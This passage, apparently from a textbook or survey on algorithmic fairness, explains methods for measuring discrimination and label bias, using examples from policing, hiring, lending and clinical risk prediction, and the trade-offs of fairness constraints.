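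Their alternative, *risk-adjusted regression*, controls only for how well a decision would serve its purpose. They applied it to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. An officer who has stopped someone may frisk them if he believes they are carrying a weapon, so the purpose is clear and the records show whether it succeeded. The method has three steps:

1. Use all the recorded information to estimate each person's risk, here the probability that a frisk would find a weapon. The model learns this from people whom officers did frisk.
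2. Compare how often officers frisked people of different races who had the same estimated risk. In a regression, the log-odds of a frisk are θ + g(risk), where θ differs by race and g is a function fitted to the data.
3. Check how far the answer would change if officers had seen signs of danger that they did not record.

The table shows the odds that officers frisked a black or Hispanic pedestrian, relative to a white one.

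| Adjusted for | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Every recorded variable | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for everything makes most of the disparity disappear. One of the controls was whether the officer had noted "furtive movements", which correlated with race but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. Adjusting for risk instead makes the disparity larger than in the raw figures, because among the pedestrians police stopped, white pedestrians were the most likely to be armed. The model estimated their average risk at 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians.

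Jung and colleagues also built artificial data in which officers ignored race itself but relied on signs that predicted risk poorly. The true risk-adjusted odds were 1.6 for black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. A regression that controlled for every variable showed almost no disparity, while risk-adjusted regression recovered both figures. In the real data, the disparities would remain even if some unrecorded sign tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of a weapon.

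The method needs a purpose that can be stated and measured. Harvard could not use it to settle the argument over the personal rating, because people disagree about what outcome admissions should produce. The method also counts any real difference in risk as a justification, including one that can be detected only by using race. A court may still forbid decisions based on such a difference, as in the Los Angeles pension case. If errors in the outcome records differ between groups, the risk estimates will contain those errors too.

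The group that is worse off can also change with the level of risk, and a single overall figure would not show this. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk black pedestrians, but the reverse was true at high risk. The choice of how to average across risk levels therefore determines which group appears worse off overall.

### Discrimination that arrives from earlier decisions

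A decision-maker can also pass on bias that someone else introduced. If police discriminate, black job applicants will have more criminal records than equally qualified white applicants, and an employer who treats the same record the same way regardless of race will still reject more of the black applicants. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) uses this example to argue that economists have measured discrimination too narrowly, by looking only at the direct effect of group identity.

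They distinguish three quantities. *Total discrimination* is the difference in how a decision-maker treats equally qualified members of two groups. *Direct discrimination* is the difference that remains when everything else the decision-maker sees about them is the same. *Systemic discrimination* is the rest, which arises because earlier decisions gave equally qualified people different records. For the pay decision at the firm above, total discrimination is 8, direct discrimination is 0 and systemic discrimination is 8.

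An ordinary audit sends employers pairs of résumés that are identical except for the names, so it can detect only direct discrimination. Bohren and colleagues proposed an *iterated audit*, which also lets the résumés differ in the ways that earlier discrimination would have made them differ. *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (Imas, 2023) describes one with 208 hiring managers. Each manager saw four résumés, drawn at random from three sets, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely each applicant was to be hired. Sets A and B differed only in group identity, while sets A and C differed in both group identity and work experience. If the average ratings were a hypothetical 7 for A, 6.5 for B and 5 for C, total discrimination would be 7 − 5 = 2, direct discrimination 7 − 6.5 = 0.5, and systemic discrimination the remaining 1.5.

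In the first of two field experiments, Bohren and colleagues found that racial discrimination accumulated over successive rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against applicants without experience, which made it harder for those applicants to get any, and later employers valued experience highly. For example, suppose 50% of white and 30% of black applicants get a first job, and later employers interview 60% of people with experience and 20% of people without, whatever their race. They would interview 40% of the white applicants and 32% of the black ones. If experience raised the chance of an interview by only 10 percentage points instead of 40, the gap would shrink from 8 points to 2.

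In the other experiment, referees used different language to describe men and women in recommendation letters, and this difference could turn into systemic discrimination when employers hired for science and technology jobs. Judge Burroughs had suspected something similar of the letters behind Harvard's personal ratings. If she was right, the admissions officers could have read every letter fairly and still given Asian Americans lower ratings than they deserved.

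The size of systemic discrimination depends on what "equally qualified" means and when we measure qualifications. Someone who never got a first job may really be less productive by the time of the second application. The whole 8-point gap is systemic discrimination if we compare people by their ability before either job, but much of it could disappear if we compare them by their present skills. The later employer could also say it did nothing wrong, which is another form of the dispute over compounding injustice.

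### Exempt and non-exempt information

So far, each variable has been either in or out of the comparison. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) instead measures how much of a score's dependence on the sensitive attribute an accepted variable can account for. The paper calls the accepted variables *critical* and the dependence they account for *exempt*. For a programming job, the result of a coding test might be critical, and that of an aptitude test useful but not critical.

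They measure dependence in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The *total disparity* is the information about an applicant's sex that one could extract from the score if one also knew the applicant's background factors, such as ability. The *non-exempt disparity* is

M = min Uni((A, Uₐ) : (R, U_b) | W).

Uni is the *unique information*, the information about (A, Uₐ) that the score side (R, U_b) provides and the critical variables W do not. Uₐ and U_b divide the background factors into two sets, and the minimum is over every way of dividing them. The definition includes background factors because a score can depend on sex without being correlated with it. If an advertiser shows a job to skilled men and unskilled women, half of each sex may see it, so the decision gives no information about sex unless one also knows who is skilled.

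Four employers show how the measure works. A is 1 for men and 0 for women, U₁ is coding ability, and U₂ is general knowledge. All three are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The last two columns apply the definitions above.

| Employer | Coding test (critical) | Other input | Score | Total disparity | Non-exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + U₁ | U₂ | A + U₁ + U₂ | 1 bit | 0 |
| 2 | U₁ | A + U₂ | A + U₁ + U₂ | 1 bit | 1 bit |
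| 3 | A + U₁ | U₁ | U₁ | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A + U₁ | U₁ | A | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

Employers 1 and 2 give each applicant the same score as each other, and that score includes an extra point for men. Employer 1's extra point comes from the coding test, so the point is exempt, while employer 2's comes from the aptitude test.

Employer 3 reads applicants' own code samples and scores them on ability alone. Among applicants with a coding-test result of 1, the women have ability 1, while the men have ability 0 and got their point from the test's bias. The employer therefore scores all of these women above all of these men. Under conditional statistical parity, this difference would count as discrimination against men, although sex has no influence on the employer's score.

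Employer 4 subtracts ability from the coding test, which leaves a score equal to the applicant's sex. The score has no unresolved discrimination as Kilbertus and colleagues define it, because every path from sex to the score passes through the critical test. But the score gives a full bit of information about sex, while the coding test alone gives only half a bit. The measure counts the extra half bit as non-exempt.

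Dutta and colleagues proved that no measure calculated from the data alone can meet all six of their desired requirements, so an auditor needs the causal model and its background factors. They also offer simpler measures that meet some of the requirements. In a shorter paper, *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features* (2020), they tried one of these on simulated advertisements for an editing job. The sensitive attribute was being a native English speaker. Past decisions had given equal weight to writing samples (critical for the job), browsing history and distance from the job. When they strongly penalised any dependence on native language, the resulting model gave distance about 14 times the weight of writing, and its agreement with past decisions fell from 98.5% to 70.2%. When they penalised only the dependence among people with similar writing scores,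 the model almost ignored browsing history and agreed with 80.8% of past decisions.

The measure cannot detect bias in a variable used as justification. Employer 1's coding test gives men an extra point unrelated to ability, and the full point counts as exempt because someone has declared the test critical.

### Dropping race without shifting its influence to the postcode

As the factory closure example showed, a postcode can contain legitimate information about a loan applicant and also stand in for race. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, study how training can strengthen a variable's role as a stand-in. They consider a clerk who sets interest rates partly by race. Half the applicants are white, and the clerk charges them one percentage point less than a base rate of 10% and everyone else one point more. The clerk also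 subtracts 0.4 points in districts where property values are rising and adds 0.4 points elsewhere, which we accept as legitimate. White people make up 75% of applicants from rising districts and 25% of applicants from the others.

| | Rate in rising districts | Rate in other districts | Average racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 8.6% (white), 10.6% (others) | 9.4% (white), 11.4% (others) | 2.4 points |
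| Model trained without race | 9.1% | 10.9% | 0.9 points |
| Race averaged out after training | 9.6% | 10.4% | 0.4 points |

The model trained without race more than doubles the difference between districts, from 0.8 points to 1.8, because it now also uses the postcode as a proxy for race. Grabowicz and colleagues call this *induced discrimination*, which they define as a change in a feature's influence that comes from its association with the sensitive attribute. To prevent it, they train the model with race, then calculate each applicant's rate once for every racial group and average the results, weighting each group by its share of the population. Race no longer affects the rate, and the difference between districts stays at 0.8 points, as in the clerk's own decisions. For a linear model, this amounts to fitting the regression with race and then dropping the race term, as with the earlier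 corrections, but the averaging also works for nonlinear models.

In simulations, Grabowicz and colleagues gradually strengthened the correlation between one feature and the sensitive attribute. An ordinary model trained without the attribute relied increasingly on that feature, while the averaged model did not. Some methods that enforce a fairness criterion during training began using the feature even when it had no effect on the outcome, because it helped them offset the influence of another feature correlated with the attribute. On the COMPAS, Adult and German credit data, most rival methods produced smaller gaps between groups than averaging did. But they were significantly less accurate, and they either used the sensitive attribute directly or changed the influence of features correlated with it.

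Averaging preserves whatever influence the postcode had in the original decisions, even if that influence was discriminatory. If the clerk had added the 0.4 points to avoid lending in black neighbourhoods, the method would keep those points. Grabowicz and colleagues acknowledge that almost any feature that improves predictions could pass as a business necessity. When a feature is itself the product of discrimination, they recommend correcting the feature first and then the final decision.

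At the firm with the biased promotions, correcting only the pay decision would leave average salaries at 84 for men and 76 for women, because pay depends on rank and not on sex. Correcting promotions first gives every employee the same 50% chance of a senior post and an expected salary of 80. This works only because we know that the men and women were equally qualified. A real firm would need a record of qualifications that its own managers had not biased.

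## Real differences in the outcome and errors in how it was recorded

A firm's biased promotions can hide discrimination in its pay. *Label bias*, which is error in the recorded label that differs between groups, is harder to notice because a model learns to reproduce the label and most fairness criteria assume the label is correct. To detect label bias, we have to distinguish the label from the quantity it stands for, such as an arrest from a crime.

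### One record, two histories

Suppose groups a and b each have 1,000 members, and police records show that 10% of group a and 16% of group b committed an offence over two years. Two histories could have produced these records.

| History | Actual offenders (a, b) | Share police catch (a, b) | Offenders on record (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven detection | 200, 200 | 50%, 80% | 100, 160 |
| Accurate records | 100, 160 | 100%, 100% | 100, 160 |

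Suppose a model predicts the record perfectly, flagging exactly the 100 and 160 people on it. Like the model that copied Berkeley's admissions decisions, it satisfies both equalized odds and calibration, whichever history is true.

If detection was uneven, the model fails both criteria when we measure it against actual offending. It flags 50% of the offenders in group a and 80% of those in group b. Among the people it doesn't flag, 11% of group a are offenders (100 of 900), compared with 5% of group b (40 of 840). The model violates demographic parity whether or not detection was uneven, so applying that criterion would mean wrongly rejecting the model when the records are accurate.

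A recorded gap can also be partly real. If 15% of group a and 20% of group b had offended, and police had caught two-thirds of the offenders in group a and four-fifths of those in group b, the record would again show 10% and 16%. Five points of that six-point gap would be a real difference.

In a causal graph, uneven detection adds the path group → policing → record, which bypasses offending. If only actual offending is a resolving variable, the label itself exhibits unresolved discrimination.

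### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. The study covered the scores, inputs and later outcomes of 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

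The algorithm did not use race. Its label was a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and it was well calibrated for costs. In the top 5% of scores, black patients cost an average of $35,541 that year and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

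The two results are compatible because care for black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated black patients' need. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made care harder to get, even for these insured patients, and that distrust and doctors' biases may also have reduced how much care they used.

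A simulation of the effect on enrolment replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. The black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, though no actual model achieved that higher figure. A more practical test trained three new models with the same inputs and method but different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

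| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of black patients. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%.

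A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Blood pressure and blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, though they are available only for patients who were tested. On these measures as well, black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. If black patients' illnesses are more likely to go undiagnosed, the count understates the disparity.

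### When another input makes the model worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that giving a poor model more inputs, as developers often do, can make it worse when the label is biased.

Suppose that in each of two districts, half the people have an 80% chance of offending in any year and the other half have a 20% chance. Police catch 80% of offenders in the heavily policed district and 40% in the other. Consider only people who had no arrest last year.

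| District | Will offend this year | Will be arrested this year |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 38% | 30% |
| Lightly policed | 46% | 18% |

A clean record is stronger evidence that someone hasn't offended where police catch most offenders. People with clean records in the heavily policed district are therefore less likely to offend than people with clean records elsewhere, but they are still more likely to be arrested. A model that predicts arrest from past arrests and district would wrongly rank them as more likely to offend. Without the district, it would give everyone with a clean record the same score.

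Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general rule for models that are linear in an extra input. Leaving that input out makes predictions of the true outcome more accurate if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs. They also reanalysed a synthetic version of the health-cost data. A model trained to predict cost from current health alone identified more high-need patients and enrolled more black patients than one that also used past costs and demographics.

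Applying the rule requires knowing how the input relates to the true outcome, which nobody recorded. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated reoffending for 25,918 people with felony arrests, using location improved or worsened the predictions depending on the relationship they assumed between location and reoffending.

### Which offences do arrests measure well?

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but risk scores such as COMPAS are usually judged against new arrests. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a study of policing in the United Kingdom, notes that evaluators often call such tools objective because people with the same age, gender and arrest record get the same prediction. That test cannot detect bias in the arrests. The study adds that the size of this bias is hard to measure and varies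 by type of crime and location.

Drug offences are among the worst cases of recording error, because they rarely have a victim who calls the police. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) divides the marijuana incidents that police recorded by the number of days of marijuana use reported in a national survey. In about 70% of roughly 2,080 counties, this enforcement rate was more than twice as high for black people as for white people. Buying habits explained part of the difference, since young black men bought marijuana more often than young white men and were more likely to buy it in public. Dividing by days of buying in public instead reduced the share of counties with a more than twofold difference to 28%.

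Victims of serious violence can often describe the offender. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compared victims' descriptions in a national survey with arrests for rape, robbery and aggravated assault. Black people made up 36% of both the offenders described and the people arrested. For white people the figures were 44% and 39%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hispanic people made up 16% of the offenders described and 21% of the people arrested, although victims may not always have recognised an offender as Hispanic.

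Offenders can face different risks of arrest even when national shares are similar. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one victim and one offender. The table shows how often these incidents led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
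| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Geography explains much of the racial difference in arrest rates. In Tennessee, for example, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in Nashville, and the rates within each city were similar for both races. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with black offenders and 5% of those with white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or that communities that trust the police less may cooperate less.

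Arrests may understate black offending relative to white offending for robbery and assault, but they appear to overstate it for marijuana. The type of offence also matters apart from race. A model trained on arrests will underestimate the risk of another rape much more than the risk of another murder.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports a gap of 12% to 19% in recorded reoffending between black and otherwise similar white people in the COMPAS data, and takes this as a strong sign that arrest is a biased measure of reoffending. Some of the gap could come from differences that the data do not record. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Plečko and Bareinboim's decomposition, in which race had almost no direct effect on recorded reoffending.

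### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Researchers who train models to read medical scans also have to separate real differences from errors in the record. In the causal graph of Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, a patient's condition influences both the scan and the recorded diagnosis. The scan also contains signs of the sensitive attribute, such as skin colour, or marks left by one hospital's equipment if the attribute is location. A model gains nothing from these signs unless the attribute is linked to the diagnosis in some other way. Jones and colleagues describe three such links:

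- *Prevalence:* the condition is more common in one group.
- *Presentation:* the same condition looks different in different groups.
- *Annotation:* doctors or software label the same condition differently in different groups.

Each can be legitimate or unfair.

| | Legitimate example | Unfair example | Remedy for the unfair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears in each racial group | Collect more data or rebalance it |
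| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later, when the disease is more advanced | Collect better data |
| Annotation | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software extracts diagnoses less accurately from Spanish reports than from English ones | Relabel all the scans consistently |

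Rebalancing can correct an unfair difference in prevalence because the difference does not change how often a given sign appears in the scans of patients with or without the disease. Suppose a sign is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. If 10% of patients have the disease, a patient with the sign has a 50% chance of having it. If half of them do, the chance is 90%. When a group's rate in the data is 50% instead of 10% only because few of its healthy members can get an appointment, analysts can give more weight to the healthy members who did get one until the rate is 10%. This lowers the estimated chance for a patient with the sign from 90% to the correct 50%.

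Rebalancing the data does not correct wrong labels. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients in each group are ill, but only 100 of those in group b are labeled ill. Counting those 100 twice brings the recorded rates close together, but the other 100 are still labeled healthy. Rebalancing also cannot help if one region's scans show only advanced disease, because it cannot add the missing images of early disease.

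A difference in presentation also complicates audits, because one group's disease may be harder to see. Jones and colleagues therefore warn that unequal accuracy is not enough to show that a model is biased. Finding that a model uses the sensitive attribute is not conclusive either. In a chest X-ray example, *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) explains that any of the three differences would lead an ordinary model to rely on a patient's sex, so an expert has to look for the cause.

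The health-cost algorithm had an annotation problem. Patients with the same need received different labels, which is why a new label helped. Jones and colleagues suggest judging whether a link is fair by asking whether it would remain in an unbiased setting where the model might be used. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would remain, but the link between a report's language and the quality of its label would not.

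### Two worldviews

People who lack evidence about how accurate a record is have to make assumptions about it. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the *construct space* of true attributes, on which one would like to base a decision, from the *observed space* of recorded attributes. Under the worldview the paper calls "what you see is what you get", recording distorts the differences between people by at most some small amount ε, so the two spaces are essentially the same.

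The opposing worldview is "we're all equal". *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives a simple version, in which every group is identical in the construct space, so any gap between groups in the record must come from how it was made.

In the police example, "what you see is what you get" fits the case where the records are accurate, and "we're all equal" fits the case where detection is uneven. Someone who trusts the record can reasonably use equalized odds or calibration, while someone who thinks the groups are equal has reason to prefer demographic parity. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that disputes over whether to treat similar individuals alike or equalize results across groups also stem from these assumptions.

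Both worldviews are extreme, and neither fits the case in which 15% of one group and 20% of the other offended, or the case in which robbery records understate a real gap. "We're all equal" can also express the moral belief that the groups would be equal without past injustice. Better records cannot settle whether that belief is true, because even an accurate count of illnesses may include some that injustice caused.

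### Checking the record

Researchers can sometimes test the assumption by relabelling a sample. In the police example, suppose investigators could find out what 500 people with no record from each group had actually done. If detection was uneven, they would expect to find about 56 offenders in group a and 24 in group b, and the estimated true rate for group a would be 10% + 90% × 11.1% = 20%. If the records were accurate, they would expect to find none. Doctors can similarly reread a sample of X-rays under a single set of rules. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend relabelling even when the sample is too small to train a model, because it can still show which inputs help to predict the true outcome.

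Investigators usually cannot establish who committed unrecorded crimes, so they need a second measurement with different sources of error. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that ticketing still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for speeding. Surveys of drug use and of crime victims serve the same purpose. A second measurement can be biased too. If one group is less willing to admit to using marijuana, for example, its enforcement rate will look too high.

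Some recent methods look for label bias without outside data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) proposes training a classifier and comparing how well it separates positive from negative labels in each group. Label bias should make the labels harder to separate in the disadvantaged group. But a difference in presentation between the groups could have the same effect, so poor separation is a reason to investigate the labels, not proof that they are wrong.

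*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) starts from a model's mistakes on test cases and calculates which training examples contributed most to them. Those examples are candidates for relabelling. The researchers tested the method by deliberately changing labels in sets of handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The test labels have to be reliable, because a model that makes the same errors as the test labels will appear to be right.

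Other methods correct the label using an assumption about how it went wrong. In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), an analyst writes rules that give the probability of each kind of labelling error in each group, and the model treats the fair label as an unobserved variable. If the analyst assumes that police catch 50% of offenders in group a and 80% in group b, the corrected rates are 20% for both groups. If the analyst assumes that police catch 80% in both groups, the corrected rates are 12.5% and 20%. The record fits both assumptions equally well, so the detection rates have to come from a source other than the record.

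### Choosing inputs that carry less of the bias

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, keep the biased label and change the inputs. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, scored by admissions officers from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then created biased labels by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting the same average from women's.

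An ordinary model received the applications as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that summarise a text. These contained so much information about gender that another model, given a random man and woman, could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. Isley and colleagues then changed the names, pronouns and other signs of gender in each application. The advantage of appearing male was

−0.67 + 2b × 0.912 points,

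where 0.912 measures how strongly those changes altered the gender that the embeddings implied. With b = 1, the advantage was about 1.2 points. With b = 2.5, almost no women ranked in the top fifth.

The −0.67 means that the model favoured women when no bias had been added to the labels. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings missed some relevant qualities that correlate with gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. They suggest that a similar omission, rather than biased hiring records, could explain why Amazon's recruiting system marked down CVs containing the word "women's". An audit that changes only the signs of gender cannot show which explanation is correct.

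Removing names, pronouns and similar clues did not solve the problem, because a model could still identify the woman in 81% of pairs. Averaging the predictions for male and female versions of each application removed the measured bias, but it also removed the 0.67 points that had compensated women for the missing information. The resulting class had fewer women and was weaker than the one the best method produced.

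That method gave the model only 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses, work history and the strength of recommendation letters. A language model scored each application on them. Of the methods tested, this one selected the highest-quality and most gender-balanced class at every level of added bias. It predicted the biased scores less accurately than the embeddings did, but predicted the original scores more accurately.

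The list works much like a set of resolving variables, and the test favoured it. Staff of the same programme helped to write the list and supplied the scores that counted as the truth, so the experiment could not reveal a bias in what they valued. The added bias also depended only on gender. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that a biased label can still give a legitimate measure the wrong weight. If women do more public service and the label understates women's merit, the model will learn to undervalue public service and will therefore mark women down, even if it is not given applicants' gender.

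## Removing a correlation that was legitimate

When a recorded gap between groups reflects a real difference, a model that has to ignore that difference will predict wrongly for some people. The example of a disease and a perfect test shows why.

### The cost of equal rates

Suppose groups a and b have 1,000 members each. A disease affects 100 people in group a and 200 in group b, and a test identifies exactly those 300. The test violates demographic parity because 10% of group a and 20% of group b test positive. Equalising the two rates would require giving some people the wrong result.

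| Positive rate in both groups | False alarms in group a | Missed cases in group b | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 15% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 20% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The same number of people get a wrong result in all three rows, 100 of the 2,000 (5%), although a missed case usually does more harm than a false alarm. Any rate below 10% or above 20% would produce more errors.

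The minimum error is the gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population, or half the gap when the groups are equally large. If group b made up a tenth of the population, the minimum would be 1%, and the only way to reach it would be to use group a's rate of 10% for everyone and miss half the cases in group b. A method that enforces parity and otherwise maximises accuracy would therefore put every error in the smaller group.

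### How training methods produce these errors

Three common methods lead to the same result when they target the total dependence between prediction and group.

A *training penalty* adds the gap to the quantity that training minimises, for example

error rate + λ × gap in positive rates,

where the developer chooses λ. In the example with equal groups, each percentage point taken off the gap adds half a point of error. If λ is below 0.5, training keeps the perfect test. If λ is above 0.5, training closes the gap and accepts errors for 5% of people.

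*Adversarial removal* trains a second model, the adversary, to infer people's group from the first model's predictions, and trains the first model to reduce the adversary's accuracy. With the perfect test, the adversary can assign everyone with a positive result to group b and everyone with a negative result to group a. It is then right about 200 + 900 = 1,100 of the 2,000 people, or 55%. Its accuracy falls to 50%, the level of chance, only when the positive rates in the two groups are equal.

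A *fair representation* converts each person's record into new features that reveal nothing about the person's group, and later models receive only those features. Having the disease is evidence of belonging to group b, so the features cannot show exactly who is ill. Every later model therefore makes diagnostic errors, even if its developer never asked for parity.

If the adversary is also given data on who is ill, the perfect test passes because its results add no further information about the group. This changes the target to equalized odds. The methods that caused predictions on the Adult data to disfavour men targeted the total gap instead.

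Equalized odds can force similar mistakes when a test is imperfect. Suppose a doctor refers everyone whose risk of a disease is at least 50%. In group a, 80 of every 100 people have a 10% risk and 20 have a 60% risk. In group b, 50 have a 10% risk and 50 have a 60% risk. Among those who turn out to be healthy, the doctor referred 10% of group a (8 of 80) and 31% of group b (20 of 65), although people with the same risk got the same treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that equalising such rates often means treating low-risk members of one group as high-risk, and high-risk members of the other as low-risk.

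### Leaving the attribute out

A model can also lose a legitimate correlation because its developer deleted the sensitive attribute. The COMPAS score does not account for sex. In Broward County, women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who used the same cut-off for both sexes would detain some women who posed less risk than men the judge released. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

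In medicine, the dispute is mostly about race. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) studied 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. It predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, using one model without race and three that included race in different ways. The table compares the model without race to the simplest of those three, which also let the effect of race vary with cancer stage. Both models flag patients whose predicted risk is at least 5%.

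| Patients | Cancer returned | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

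Without race, the model missed recurrences more often in all three minority groups than in white patients. It was also badly calibrated for Black patients, underestimating the risk of those most likely to relapse. Including race largely corrected the calibration. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race could worsen care for minority patients.

The results are more mixed than that conclusion. By a rough calculation from these rates, the model with race caught about nine more recurrences among minority patients than the model without it, only one of them in a Black patient, and missed about ten more among white patients. Overall, the two models missed almost the same share (7.2% without race and 7.3% with it). On a measure that weighs recurrences found against false alarms, including race improved results for Hispanic and Asian patients but worsened them for white and Black patients.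 Flagging every Hispanic patient would have scored better on this measure than using any of the four models for that group. The two more elaborate models, which let race change the effect of every other variable, separated high-risk from low-risk patients less well than the model without race.

*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* (December 2025) also found that changing the model moved errors between groups. The model was best calibrated for every group when it included race and ethnicity. With these included, it rated more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer as intermediate or high risk, but fewer of the Asian and white women who would.

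### When one group's records are less reliable

Race can also be useful because the same entry in a medical record means different things for different groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, used data from 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. One predictor was a family history of the disease. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of the cancer, but 5.9% of them reported a family history, compared with 8.4% of white participants. Black participants also said more often that they did not know their family history.

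A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants and not at all among Black participants. A model without race had to apply a single 26% increase to everyone, so it overstated the effect of family history for Black participants and understated it for white ones. It also underestimated Black participants' risk overall. Adding race and letting the effect of family history differ between groups raised the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The model's ability to rank people by risk hardly improved.

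Zink and colleagues attribute much of the difference to family histories missing from Black participants' records, but these gaps alone could hardly make the association disappear. If 8.4% of Black participants really had a family history and it carried the same risk as for white participants, the unreported cases would lower the measured increase in odds only from 74% to about 71%. Wrongly reported histories, or a weaker link in this population, would have to explain most of the rest. The adjusted model may still predict better whatever the cause, but better record-keeping would solve less of the problem than the title suggests.

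### When the adjustment was the suspected error

Doctors estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product that muscles release. For years, a standard equation raised the result for Black patients by about 16%. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a 2025 review, traces this to a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle on average, and reports that the adjustment delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney when their estimate falls to 20. The adjustment would have raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9, which is too high to qualify.

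International guidelines now advise against using race in these equations. Lung tests had a similar problem. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) describes how an American Thoracic Society panel decided to stop considering race when interpreting these tests, because doctors were failing to diagnose lung disease in Black patients.

Removing the kidney adjustment can also harm patients if the lower estimates are wrong, because doctors use the same figure to set doses of cancer drugs. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer*, a 2025 review, describes a simulation with 340 Black patients from early-stage drug trials. Without the race term, the number who would be ineligible for a drug or need a different dose rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The change protects these patients from overdoses if the new estimates are right, but some will get too little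 treatment if the estimates are too low.

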